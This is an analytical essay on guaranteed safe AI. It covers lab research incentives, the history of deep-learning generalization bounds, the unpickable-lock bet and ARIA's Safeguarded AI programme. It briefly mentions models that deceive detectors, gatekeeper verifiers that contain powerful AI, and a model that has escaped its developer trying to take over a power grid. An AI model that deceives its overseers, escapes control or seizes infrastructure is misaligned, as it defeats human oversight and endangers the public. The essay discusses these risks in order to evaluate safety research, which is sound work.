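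Defenders of fast feedback can also point to the history of science. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous ether, a medium supposed to carry light, although they had no good evidence for it. Physicists gave up the idea after the 1887 Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity.

Sparse autoencoders complicate the argument for both sides. They show that researchers can spend years working from a theory about what would prove useful before anyone tests it. Yet that research did have a metric, which improved as intended but was the wrong one to track. Nanda and colleagues warn that proxy tasks can fail in the same way. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now" would score very well on a benchmark but miss real deception.

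Gao describes a subtler distortion, in which researchers can end up choosing a measure of understanding for the results it gives them. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures his field can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. Moving to a stricter measure makes results look less impressive, and nobody wants to write a paper that does this. Gao proposes that the field reward rigour more.

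### Would the labs have stayed out anyway?

The evidence so far suggests that fast feedback influences which projects a safety team pursues. It doesn't show that fast feedback kept the labs from working on guaranteed safe AI, because at least three other explanations would also account for the lack of such work.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) concluded that business incentives increasingly shape the leading companies' research priorities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches. It also noted two approaches that academics and civil society groups were exploring but that appeared in none of the companies' papers. Surveys like these can find gaps, but a list of publications can't show why they exist, and companies have good reasons to keep some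 safety work secret.

Commercial interests and research culture are also hard to separate because they often favour the same projects. Anthropic observed in its 2023 essay that techniques for making models safer are often economically valuable too, and hoped this would encourage developers to invest in them. The flattery project described earlier, for example, would appeal equally to experimentalists and sales staff.

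Nonprofits also have limited budgets, so cost constrains safety work even without commercial pressure. A verified system needs specialists to write the specification and the proofs, and to revise both whenever the system changes. Nanda and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in their own field: "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." They say each extra layer of complexity makes a method harder to run on a frontier model.

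Finally, the labs' researchers may have considered guarantees and concluded that they won't work. In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he could see no realistic world in which people understood models well enough to give robust guarantees. He was talking about interpretability, which guaranteed safe AI need not rely on, but DeepMind's broader safety plan expresses similar doubts about theory. These judgements can't be wholly separated from culture, though. Someone who has spent years watching simple methods beat elaborate ones will expect proofs to disappoint, and if labs mostly hire such people, agreement among their staff is weaker evidence against guarantees than it looks.

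The explanations do make different predictions.

| Main cause | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for fast, legible results | Labs also drop slow experimental programmes, and take up proof methods once these have an accepted score | A lab ignores a proof method that does well on a benchmark it already trusts |
| Commercial pressure | Researchers with similar training but nothing to sell work on guarantees much more often | Well-funded non-profits and public institutes avoid guarantees just as much |
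| Cost | Labs verify more of their systems as proofs get cheaper | Proofs become cheap and the labs still stay out |
| Honest judgement | Researchers give the same view in private and after leaving, and change it after a convincing demonstration | Internal records show that researchers wanted to try and managers refused |

The DeepMind case fits the first prediction about selection. Complete reverse-engineering was experimental and involved no proofs, yet it lost out to work that could be checked more quickly, so the labs' habits need not reflect a dislike of mathematics. But DeepMind had supported the programme for years, and Gao was still pursuing something like it at OpenAI, so slow results don't always rule a project out.

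To judge the effect of commercial pressure, it is natural to compare the labs with the public sector. The British agency ARIA has no product to sell and funds work on guarantees, but that choice may reflect the conviction of one person who works there, Dalrymple, more than the lack of a product. Researchers outside the AI companies had argued for much the same practical approach to interpretability before Nanda's team adopted it, which suggests that people can reach that view without working at a lab.

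The labs' own explanations can't settle the matter, because the reasons people give may differ from the causes. Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, and say that they have a lot of autonomy. There is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but they can't observe what Google would have done if they had asked for ten more years of reverse-engineering. Their openness is also unusual. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanked Nanda because "most people pivot quietly", and outsiders have little evidence about programmes that end quietly or never start.

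On present evidence, selection for fast results explains which projects thrive inside a lab's safety team better than it explains why the labs never took up guaranteed safe AI. The labs may have sincerely believed it would fail, and that could have been reason enough. The prediction about labour may be the easiest to test from outside, because AI agents that write proofs would reduce the labour without changing anyone's research culture.

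## Did the record of deep-learning theory discredit theory-first safety?

Machine-learning researchers have a particular reason to expect little from proofs. For decades, theorists have tried to prove how well a trained model will do on data it has never seen. When large neural networks began to succeed, the standard theorems gave no useful figure for them, and engineers went ahead anyway. Anyone watching could easily conclude that AI safety shouldn't wait for theory either. Judging that conclusion requires some understanding of the theorems, the simplest of which takes only a few lines of algebra to derive.

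### A bound for a finite set of models

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on a trained model's error on new data from the same source as its training data. Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Its training error is the share of its n training photographs that it gets wrong, and its true error is the share it would get wrong among all photographs from that source.

The first case is a single model that someone chose before seeing any of the photographs. If the photographs are independent random draws, the model's training error estimates its true error as an opinion poll estimates public opinion. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, implies that with n photographs, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more is at most e<sup>−2nt²</sup>. With 50,000 photographs, the chance of an excess of one percentage point or more is at most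 about 1 in 22,000.

Training breaks this argument, because developers pick the model after seeing the data. They search a huge set of models and keep one that scores well, and it may have scored well by luck. The remedy is to make it unlikely that any model in the set is that lucky. Call the set H and the number of models in it |H|. The chance that at least one model has a gap of t or more is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which is |H|e<sup>−2nt²</sup>. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

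true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The added term depends on the size of the set of models only through its logarithm, so even a large set increases it surprisingly little. The table gives this term for 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05.

| Set of possible models | Natural logarithm of its size | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| One model, chosen in advance | 0 | 0.005 |
| A million models | 13.8 | 0.013 |
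| Every model that fits in a file of 8,000 bits | 5,545 | 0.24 |
| Every setting of a million 32-bit parameters | 22.2 million | 14.9 |

The last row describes a neural network that is small by modern standards. Its parameters take up 32 million bits, so they have 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> possible settings, and even the logarithm of that number is enormous. The bound guarantees only that the error rate is below the training error plus 1,490%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because it holds for every model, including one that is always wrong. Bringing the added term down to even 100% would take about 11 million photographs.

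Now suppose developers can compress the trained network into 8,000 bits, using a file format they fixed beforehand, and the compressed version gets only 2% of the training photographs wrong. The set now contains 2<sup>8,000</sup> models, and the true error of the compressed network is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. Guessing would give an error of 50%, so this bound is loose but informative.

### Networks that memorise noise

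A 2016 experiment at Google showed how badly the usual explanations fitted neural networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so there was no relation between pictures and labels to learn. They then trained ordinary image classifiers on this data without changing the settings.

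One of these networks had about 1.6 million parameters. When trained on the true labels, with no special measures against memorising, it classified every training image correctly and about 86% of new ones. When trained on random labels, it still matched every training label but classified only 9.8% of new images correctly, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95% of a million random labels. Networks could even fit images made of random noise.

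This was awkward for theory because the standard measures of complexity describe a network's capacity rather than what it has learned. One of them, Rademacher complexity, measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. A set that fits them perfectly gets the worst possible value, and the resulting bound is vacuous. The value is also the same whether the network has learned to recognise animals or memorised noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment also rules out the possibility that training confines networks to a small, simple set of models. In such a set, a model's training error stays close to its true error, which is high for random labels, so a network trained on them would have had a high training error, but it had almost none.

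Techniques that discourage complicated solutions could not account for the difference either. Zhang and colleagues found that switching off two common ones lowered the network's accuracy on new images by about three percentage points. *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* (2018) described the resulting mood, in which most practitioners were convinced that deep learning worked but its success remained a mystery.

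### The first useful bounds, and a new doubt

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained, to their knowledge, the first explicit non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with more parameters than training examples. They trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 55,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They then added random noise to the trained weights and searched for the amounts of noise that gave the best bound. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise takes only a few bits to describe, so the method is a form of compression.

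Their theorem, a PAC-Bayes bound, replaces ln|H| with a measure of how far the noisy weights have moved from a distribution chosen before training. For a network with 471,000 parameters, this measure was 5,144, close to the figure for the 8,000-bit file. Counting all the parameters at 32 bits each would have given more than ten million.

The resulting bounds on the error rate ranged from 16% to 22%. The same calculation gave 135% for random labels, so the method could distinguish learning from memorising. But the bounds were loose, since the noisy networks misclassified about 3% of new images. The bounds also applied only to a network that draws fresh random weights for every prediction, which isn't how people use neural networks.

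Two years later, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), at Carnegie Mellon, questioned the main method of proof, uniform convergence. This method shows that training error and true error are close for every model in a set at once, and the derivation above is a simple version of it. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, they first computed several published bounds for networks trained on MNIST. Under some training settings, a sixteenfold increase in data cut the measured error by about 70% but made the bounds more than six times larger.

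Nagarajan and Kolter then built a case in which the method could not work. They trained a network to classify points in a 1,000-dimensional space by which of two spheres each point was on. The spheres had the same centre, and the outer one was only 10% larger than the inner one. With enough training data, the network rarely misclassified new points. They next moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were 60,000 of them.

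By themselves, the moved points look exactly like a fresh random sample, since they too lie evenly over the two spheres. A uniform-convergence proof can exclude a small fraction of unlucky samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every model. Each trained network has its own bad sample, so the proof can't exclude them all, and the best bound it can give is nearly vacuous. This has been proved for a simpler linear classifier, where the bound on the gap is at least 1 − ε even if the set contains only models that training really produces, each with a true error of at most ε.

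Nagarajan and Kolter deliberately put "may" in their title. They left open the possibility that uniform convergence works when developers explicitly penalise complicated solutions, and they suggested other methods of proof that might succeed.

### Theory catches up with language models

Language models were a harder case. The basic theorem needs independent examples, but the words in a document depend on one another, so a whole document counts as one example, and modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) achieved the first non-vacuous bounds by compressing models so severely that they wrote poor text. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count each token (a word or piece of a word)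 as a data point. The extra data points let them compress less and obtain non-vacuous bounds for models as large as Meta's LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that people were using.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened this approach for models trained at the most efficient ratio of data to size, about twenty tokens per parameter. It measures error by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and each parameter compressed to three bits, the paper proves that the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8. The training loss is around 2, so the true loss is at most about 3.8, compared with about 11 for uniform guessing. The model therefore gives the right token a typical probability of about 1 in 7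 on its training data, and the bound guarantees about 1 in 45, compared with 1 in 50,000 for guessing.

They tested the theory on Pythia, a family of open models, using versions with up to several billion parameters. The bounds improved as the models grew, contrary to the old worry that more parameters must weaken the guarantee.

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the theory had never really failed, and that theorists had the right tools decades ago but much of the field overlooked them. The simple bound gives every model the same share of the failure probability δ, but researchers can decide before training to give larger shares to models with shorter descriptions. A model that compresses well then gets a tight bound, however many complicated models the network could have represented. Zhang and colleagues had written that no one had yet found a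 formal measure by which such enormous networks were simple. Wilson's measure is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the trained network, and the size of the compressed file gives an upper limit on that length.

Wilson also reproduced the puzzle without a neural network. He fitted curves using powers of x up to the 150th, with a penalty that grew steeply for higher powers. The method drew sensible curves through structured data, yet it could also pass through every point of pure noise. He thinks large networks, like this method, can memorise data but are biased toward simple solutions.

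Wilson makes a strong case that deep learning is consistent with old theorems, but it is less clear that anyone could have predicted its success from them. His method for computing a bound is to train the network, then measure its training error and the size of the stored file. The theorem doesn't predict that a network will compress well, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to prefer simpler solutions.

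Wilson also disagrees with Nagarajan and Kolter about what a bound on a compressed network shows. In their linear example, deleting the noisy part of the classifier gives a good bound for what remains, but they proved that no such bound could extend to the original. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals. The disagreement matters less to someone who wants a guarantee, because a developer could release the compressed network.

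Progress since then has been uneven. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) still describes useful bounds for language models as notoriously difficult to derive, and instead bounds the error of prompts, the written instructions given to a fixed model. There are far fewer possible prompts than possible networks, but still very many. For a prompt of 100 tokens chosen using 500 examples, the simple bound adds about 1.04 to the error rate measured on those examples. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous unless researchers give plausible prompts more weight in advance.

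*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the count of parameters with a count of learned features. Its bound for GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, is 14.84 bits per token, which is only just non-vacuous because guessing would give 15.62. The model's measured loss was 7.37 bits. By July 2026, researchers had also addressed one of the newer forms of training, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

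### Does anyone at the labs draw the lesson?

The argument from this history to AI safety would run roughly as follows:

1. For years, theorists could not explain why large networks did well on new data.
2. Engineers made rapid progress anyway, by training networks and measuring the results.
3. Safety research is like the rest of machine learning in the respects that matter.
4. So safety researchers should not wait for theory.

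Many people at the labs knew the first two premises from their own work. All the researchers behind the random-label experiment did the work at Google Brain or Google DeepMind. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, came close to stating the third premise when he treated alignment research as very similar to machine-learning research in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

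Leike planned to postpone theoretical work on alignment, but he did not conclude from the record of deep-learning theory that such work was discredited. In his 2022 essay *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, he wrote that his team worked iteratively, from a few guiding ideas "rather than any formal theory", and called this "quite unsatisfactory". His sketch of a lasting solution includes a mathematical theory of alignment and formal verification. He expected most of that work to be feasible only with heavy automation, so he proposed first building an AI system that could help with it.

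Anthropic's footnote about local minima is closer to the argument, but it concerns how networks train, not how well they perform on new data. DeepMind's safety researchers doubt that theory can yet supply guarantees, but they still consider formal methods worth funding. The history of learning theory is therefore a plausible but undocumented influence on the labs' choices, and it may help explain why their researchers expect proofs to disappoint.

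### Where the analogy breaks down

Engineers could do without generalization bounds because they had a better way to get the same information. They set some labelled images aside before training and tested the finished model on them. Because they chose the model before looking at these images, the argument for a single model applies. With 10,000 such images, they could be 95% confident that the true error was at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error. Dziugaite and Roy needed an elaborate calculation to prove that a network's error was below 16%, while testing it on held-out images put the error near 3%.

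Deep-learning theory proved less useful than an easy experiment, testing on held-out examples, which has its own mathematical guarantee. The third premise of the argument holds only where safety researchers have an experiment as good as that one. They often do for common faults such as flattery, which a developer can provoke thousands of times and count. They have no set of examples to hold out for a catastrophe that might happen once, under conditions nobody has tried.

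Even tight generalization bounds would not fill that gap, because they limit average error, while the worst failures may be very rare. Suppose an AI system handles ten million requests a day and a theorem guarantees that it fails on at most one in 10,000. That permits a thousand failures a day, each of which could be anything from a spelling mistake to instructions for making a nerve agent.

A developer could define failure as causing serious harm and bound the probability of that instead, but this would require an enormous amount of data. For the 8,000-bit model, the simple bound needs nearly three quadrillion examples to reduce the added term to one in a million. A sharper version, for models that make no mistakes on the training data, needs about 5.5 billion. Both figures assume that someone can correctly label every example as harmful or harmless.

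Both also assume that the new data come from the same source as the old. But attackers choose their inputs, and an AI agent's own actions can put it in situations unlike any in its training data. In the experiment with the two spheres, the network made few mistakes on average over random points, yet anyone who knew the training data could write down thousands of points that it would get wrong. In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, Leike noted the same mismatch between inputs that follow a probability distribution and verification that has to cover every edge case.

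The bounds for language models are narrower still. Finzi and colleagues bound how well a model predicts the next token after the kinds of text already in its training data, and they acknowledge that the quality of what the model writes may matter more. A model that predicts human writing extremely well will also predict the text of a convincing fraud just as well. If theorists had produced tight bounds in 2016, they would have explained a great deal about deep learning but settled very little about safety.

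Guaranteed safe AI does not depend on these bounds either. In the DNA example, if the AI system that proposes sequences generalizes badly, the verifier rejects more of them and the laboratory gets less work done, but the guarantee still holds. Proofs that limit what a network can output in the worst case are separate from these bounds and use different mathematics.

Learning theory could matter indirectly to guaranteed safe AI. If engineers train the world model on data, they need to know how far they can trust it to generalize to new situations. A guarantee about average performance would again be too weak, because a sound over-approximation must never omit a possible outcome. The history gives some reason to doubt that theorists will soon be able to provide this kind of assurance for a learned world model.

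The history partly supports DeepMind's argument about timing. Engineers built large networks years before anyone had useful bounds for them, and the bounds for LLaMA2-70B came about a year after Meta released it. A theory of safety that arrived equally late might be of no use for the first dangerous systems. But a developer could compute a safety guarantee after training and hold back the release until the result was good enough, so the delay that matters is the one between training and release.

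The same history can support the opposite conclusion. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that aligning AI by choosing its training data requires a deep understanding of how data shape a model's structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. Learning theory predicts that training can favour a simpler model over a more accurate one. Wilson regards this preference for simplicity as the reason networks do well on new data, but *You Are What You Eat* treats it as a danger, because human values are complicated and a model might settle on a simpler substitute that fits the training data nearly as well. On this view, the lack of a good theory is a reason to work harder on one before relying on training to make powerful systems safe. The theory may not be ready in time, however, and developers who go ahead without it will still need tests.

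## Do guaranteed safe AI programmes have milestones they could fail?

Learning theorists could always compare their bounds with results on held-out examples. Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) has no standing measure of that kind, and its critics complain that this makes the work hard to judge, though they don't all mean the same thing by that.

### Unfalsifiable, premature or vague

A research programme is unfalsifiable if no result could count against it. It is premature if a fair test will be possible only later, for instance once AI systems can write long proofs with little compute. It is vague if people could agree on a test now but haven't yet.

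The charge of vagueness comes from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. In August 2024 he commented on *Provably Safe AI*, a list of fourteen projects drawn up by Steve Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, who both co-wrote the 2024 paper. (The list shares its title with Tegmark's talk.) Hatfield-Dodds wrote that most of the proposals were "far too vague for me to have an opinion on". He strongly supported the research as one part of a mix, but he had turned down an offer to co-write the 2024 paper because he thought it too enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods. He later gave a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

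Google DeepMind and OpenAI come closest to calling the work premature, since both suggest that verification may become practical only later. A commenter on the project list doubted that anyone would soon manage to define the attacks a powerful AI might attempt, because cryptographers had needed decades to define ideas of security that seem much simpler.

The charge that GS AI is unfalsifiable would have some basis, though neither Hatfield-Dodds nor the labs, in their main safety statements, make it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet money on the outcome, which would make little sense if he thought it untestable. But a GS AI guarantee holds only relative to a world model, so after an accident a defender can always blame the model and keep the method. The theorem about the gate controller, for example, remains true even when a relay is welded. To rule out that excuse, a programme has to commit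 to a world model and a set of attacker powers in advance, then let outsiders try to break the physical system.

### Fourteen projects

Few of the fourteen projects have a finishing line of that sort.

| Kind of project | What Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed | What could count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Better ways to write them; a library of reusable ones | Hard to say, since any progress is an improvement |
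| Languages | Translation between the many languages for writing proofs and verified programs | A theorem proved in one remains unusable in another |
| Machine learning | A formal library of standard methods, with proved bounds on their behaviour | The bounds are vacuous |
| Physical models | Formal versions of the engineering disciplines, mechanical engineering in particular; simulated copies of real systems | Real objects do things the model excludes |
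| Security | Formal models of security and cryptography | Attackers break a system that the model calls secure |
| Demonstrations | Provable safety in one domain; an unpickable lock; tamper-evident hardware; small secure networks | Someone breaks the finished object |
| Process and policy | A development process for GS AI; shared standards and treaty enforcement | Hard to say |

The right-hand column is an interpretation. Goldhaber and Omohundro set no deadlines, and when Hatfield-Dodds proposed bets, Omohundro said he was arguing only that the projects should happen, not predicting that they would. He saw no huge barriers to them, but ten years without a single project would not disprove his claim that they should happen.

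The same document describes a hopeful future in which, during 2025, groups adapt Meta's Llama 4 model to produce verified software and hardware, and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. Nothing like that happened, but Goldhaber and Omohundro had called it a potential scenario, so this is weak evidence against the research.

Hatfield-Dodds found two projects definite enough to bet on. One was the machine-learning library, which he expected to fail because the chips that run large models don't give exactly repeatable results and use several formats for rounding numbers. Nobody in the discussion took that bet. The other was the "provably unpickable mechanical lock", which he called "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach".

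### The lock bet

The proposal was to simulate mechanical locks and ways of picking them, then find a design that provably cannot be picked. Omohundro explained in the comments why he thought this was possible. In an ordinary lock, the parts that sense the key's shape also check whether it is the right key, so a picker can learn about the correct key by feeling how those parts respond. Omohundro wanted to physically separate the sensing from the checking, so that nothing an attacker can reach carries any information about the correct key.

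Goldhaber accepted the bet, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Under the terms they settled in the comments, Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless three things exist by then:

- a formally verified design for a mechanical lock
- a proof that the design cannot be mechanically picked, covering at least a thousand possible keys
- three consistent physical copies

If all three exist, experts get until the end of 2027 to pick the lock, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon, with the design available to them beforehand. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each man gives half his stake to charity.

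Goldhaber at first saw no need for three copies, since even one prototype would have been an important experiment. He agreed after Hatfield-Dodds answered that a lock people can make only once is of little practical use, and that a contest might end early if somebody bent a part.

Defining "picking" was harder. One commenter asked about a purpose-built device that opens the lock without damage, using a mechanical method no locksmith would recognise. The commenter thought this should probably count, unless the device was a robot arm that took the master key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another asked whether an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors was a "pick". Omohundro replied that any claim of security is relative to a stated class of attackers.

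Another commenter thought it would be a mistake to settle the definition of picking before betting, because any specification will have unforeseen holes and finding a good definition is a large part of what the lock's designers have to prove they can do. Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber left disputes to an arbiter, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, who said he would probably follow his colleagues' majority vote. They had turned one line of a wish list into a test with dates and numbers, but the test still relies on human judgement to decide how the specification applies to real events.

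In a later comment Goldhaber put his chance of winning below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical engineering to start in the previous six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much help from AI could achieve alone. Leaving aside the charity outcomes, the bet's odds let him break even with a one-in-eleven chance, about 9%. He therefore never had to think he would probably win, and the figure is a smaller retreat than it looks. As of July 2026 the discussion contained no concession, and the bet was unresolved, with the first deadline more than two months away.

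### What a loss would show

Goldhaber could lose because nobody tries to build the lock, because somebody tries and can't finish it, or because an expert opens the finished lock. The first now looks most likely and would be the least informative. Hatfield-Dodds had said he was willing to make the bet depend on a registered attempt, which would have distinguished not trying from failing, but the final terms don't include that condition. If nobody has tried by December, the result will show that GS AI's supporters overestimated how soon anyone would take up such a project, not that the project was impossible.

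It would be far more damaging if an expert picked a verified lock. A lock is an easy case because it is small, its physics is familiar and its attackers are human, yet the designers' model would still have left out something that mattered. It would then be hard to believe that a world model of a biology laboratory was sound.

A win for Goldhaber would also have limits. It would show that engineers can model one small device, a lock, well enough to stop skilled people from opening it, which would be a real advance on relying on tests alone. But it would not show how any AI system behaves, and human bodies and societies would still be far harder to model than a lock.

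### ARIA's programme

The lock bet included no money to build a lock. The main funded test of GS AI is Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 paper. The programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was subtitled "constructing guaranteed safety". Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, has since taken over, and in May 2026 she published a substantially different second version of the document.

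| | Original thesis (early 2024) | Version 2 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that frontier AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper" | Make formal modelling and verification much faster and broader, to strengthen society's resilience |
| Technical areas | Scaffolding, machine learning, applications | Tooling, applications |
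| £18 million | Earmarked for adapting AI models to the programme's methods | Moved to tooling |
| First applications | Control of physical systems in business and safety-critical settings | Cybersecurity, with physical systems and scientific modelling to follow |

A gatekeeper does the job of the verifier in the DNA example. In its call for teams to do the machine-learning work, ARIA originally hoped for "global deployment of Safeguarded AI workflows" and wanted strict precautions against leaks of the resulting models.

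The machine-learning part ended abruptly. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues, shortly before applications closed, that he would more likely than not choose none of the teams. General-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he now thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without a specialised effort. ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

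What happened to the applications money is less clear. Longterm Wiki's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* also lists a cancelled £8.4 million phase of applications work, but rates its entry only partly confirmed. In version 2 of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann confirms the £18 million and describes the applications area as refocused.

Most of the technical novelty is now in the tools. Existing proof software is designed for human users, who work slowly and store their work as text. ARIA wants a shared database in which many AI agents build models and proofs in parallel, and which can reject any new claim that lacks a valid proof. The design relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Suppose an AI controls a swinging crane and someone wants to prove that the load always comes to rest. One way is to find a quantity, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl, that falls at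 every moment until the load is still. Finding such a quantity for a complicated controller can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. An AI can do the search without anyone having to trust it, because a small, well-tested program checks the result.

### Could the new version fail?

Ammann defines success within the programme's lifetime as "credible proof points", meaning demonstrations on systems that matter and a toolkit that makes them possible. The programme will have failed by that definition if ARIA reaches the end of 2027 with nothing that real users have tried.

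But the definition leaves a lot of room short of that. Ammann does not specify how large a verified system must be or how much cheaper its proof must be. She plans to keep "recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier". This is reasonable while AI is changing so quickly, but it is hard to miss a target that changes every few months. She also expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme has ended. ARIA could then take credit for any successes without having to answer for it if there were none.

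In his interview, Dalrymple had named a verified firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration. It would protect the kind of open-internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now rely on. This would make a good milestone because a team could publish the specification, put the firewall into service and pay experts to attack it, much as in the lock bet.

Ammann's document reports plans and funding but no completed demonstration. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of the projects under way, Keystone, which ARIA funds through a 2026 call on cybersecurity. A company that serves a language model to thousands of customers uses elaborate shortcuts to share each chip among them. A fault could leak one customer's data to another or let an attacker bring the service down. Keystone's researchers want a machine-checked proof that the software with these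 shortcuts still matches a simple mathematical description of what it should do.

This is a well-defined task that the researchers could fail at, but the work has moved far from the original question. A perfect proof would establish that the server runs the model faithfully, but the model could still give somebody instructions for making a nerve agent.

### Learning or retreat?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that scientists eventually revise every research programme. He thought a revision was healthy if it led to new predictions that might be wrong, and unhealthy if it only protected the old ones. ARIA's two main changes get different results on that test.

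Cancelling the machine-learning work looks like learning from a mistake. Dalrymple had been wrong about how fast general models would improve, said so publicly, and gave up a large part of his plan. He then predicted that ordinary frontier models would soon be able to do much of what the specialised teams would have done, and ARIA could find out by 2027 that this is false. His evidence is limited because he relied partly on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI models can complete, and the trend he cited was for software. Models that are good at software may not be good at deciding what a world model has left out.

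Giving up the gatekeeper consensus is closer to a retreat. ARIA originally planned to use working demonstrations to persuade governments and companies to put powerful AI behind a verifier. It dropped that goal because timely international agreement had become less likely. It had not yet produced a demonstration, so it never tested whether a good one would persuade anyone. Ammann keeps a weaker form of the idea, hoping that deployed systems with guarantees will change what people believe is achievable.

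Engineers have already hit the new first target on a smaller scale. A decade ago HACMS, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, put verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the verified parts held up against hired attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, now runs ARIA. Ammann acknowledges this precedent and argues that the remaining problem is effort, because proofs become very laborious as systems grow. Success in cybersecurity would therefore show that AI has made verification less laborious. It would be little evidence of whether anyone can write a world model for open-ended AI behaviour, which is where critics always thought guaranteed safe AI would fail.

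The new aim may still be a good one. Hatfield-Dodds had complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about powerful AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary, though he granted that these were often different people. The revised programme is less open to that objection because it promises much less about powerful AI.

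Others have moved in the same direction. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security field, recommends proving that AI agents can operate only within approved systems and that limits on copying data out of those systems hold, though it accepts that verification can't remove every risk. A study summarised in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) examines whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure AI runs on. This work applies verification to the systems around a model and leaves the model's own behaviour to other methods.

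Whether that still counts as AI safety depends partly on how one defines the term. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* concedes that hardened infrastructure is a public good whatever one thinks about AI, but argues that superhuman AI could justify spending far more on it. For example, a hardened power grid might make it harder for a model that had escaped its developer to take over. This is a coherent reason to fund the work, but it assumes that a model may misbehave, which the original programme hoped to prevent.

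### Waiting for better tools

Hatfield-Dodds later called GS AI "vaporware", a word for products that companies announce but never deliver. One defender thought this was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old, ARIA and others were funding projects that would serve as tests, and no GS AI researcher that the defender knew of had promised significant results in 2024. Several had said openly that they would clarify the concepts first and then use upcoming AI tools.

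The record supports the defender on that last point. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote that their field should prepare for powerful future tools rather than put large efforts into building with existing ones. They suggested that a software team might need a year to produce a safe control system for a factory, but that two years later an AI tool might produce a verified version in an afternoon, given a specification.

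The two years are up, and some of the tools now exist. AI systems have become much better at proving theorems. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one specialist describes directing a fleet of AI agents to build a verified system of a kind that used to take expert teams years. He says his experience may not generalise, and his expertise in formal methods made him more likely than most to succeed. But his result is at least the kind the defenders predicted.

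As the tools improve, the argument for patience gets weaker. In 2024, a missing demonstration could mean that proofs still took too much work. If AI takes over most of that work and verified physical systems still don't appear, the more likely explanation will be that people can't write adequate world models and specifications, or that factories and laboratories change too slowly. One commenter on the project list had predicted the second problem. He thought AI might well do the proving, but that rebuilding physical infrastructure and changing how people work would still take something like a Manhattan Project lasting five to ten years. Omohundro expected society to make big changes only after AI had caused disasters.

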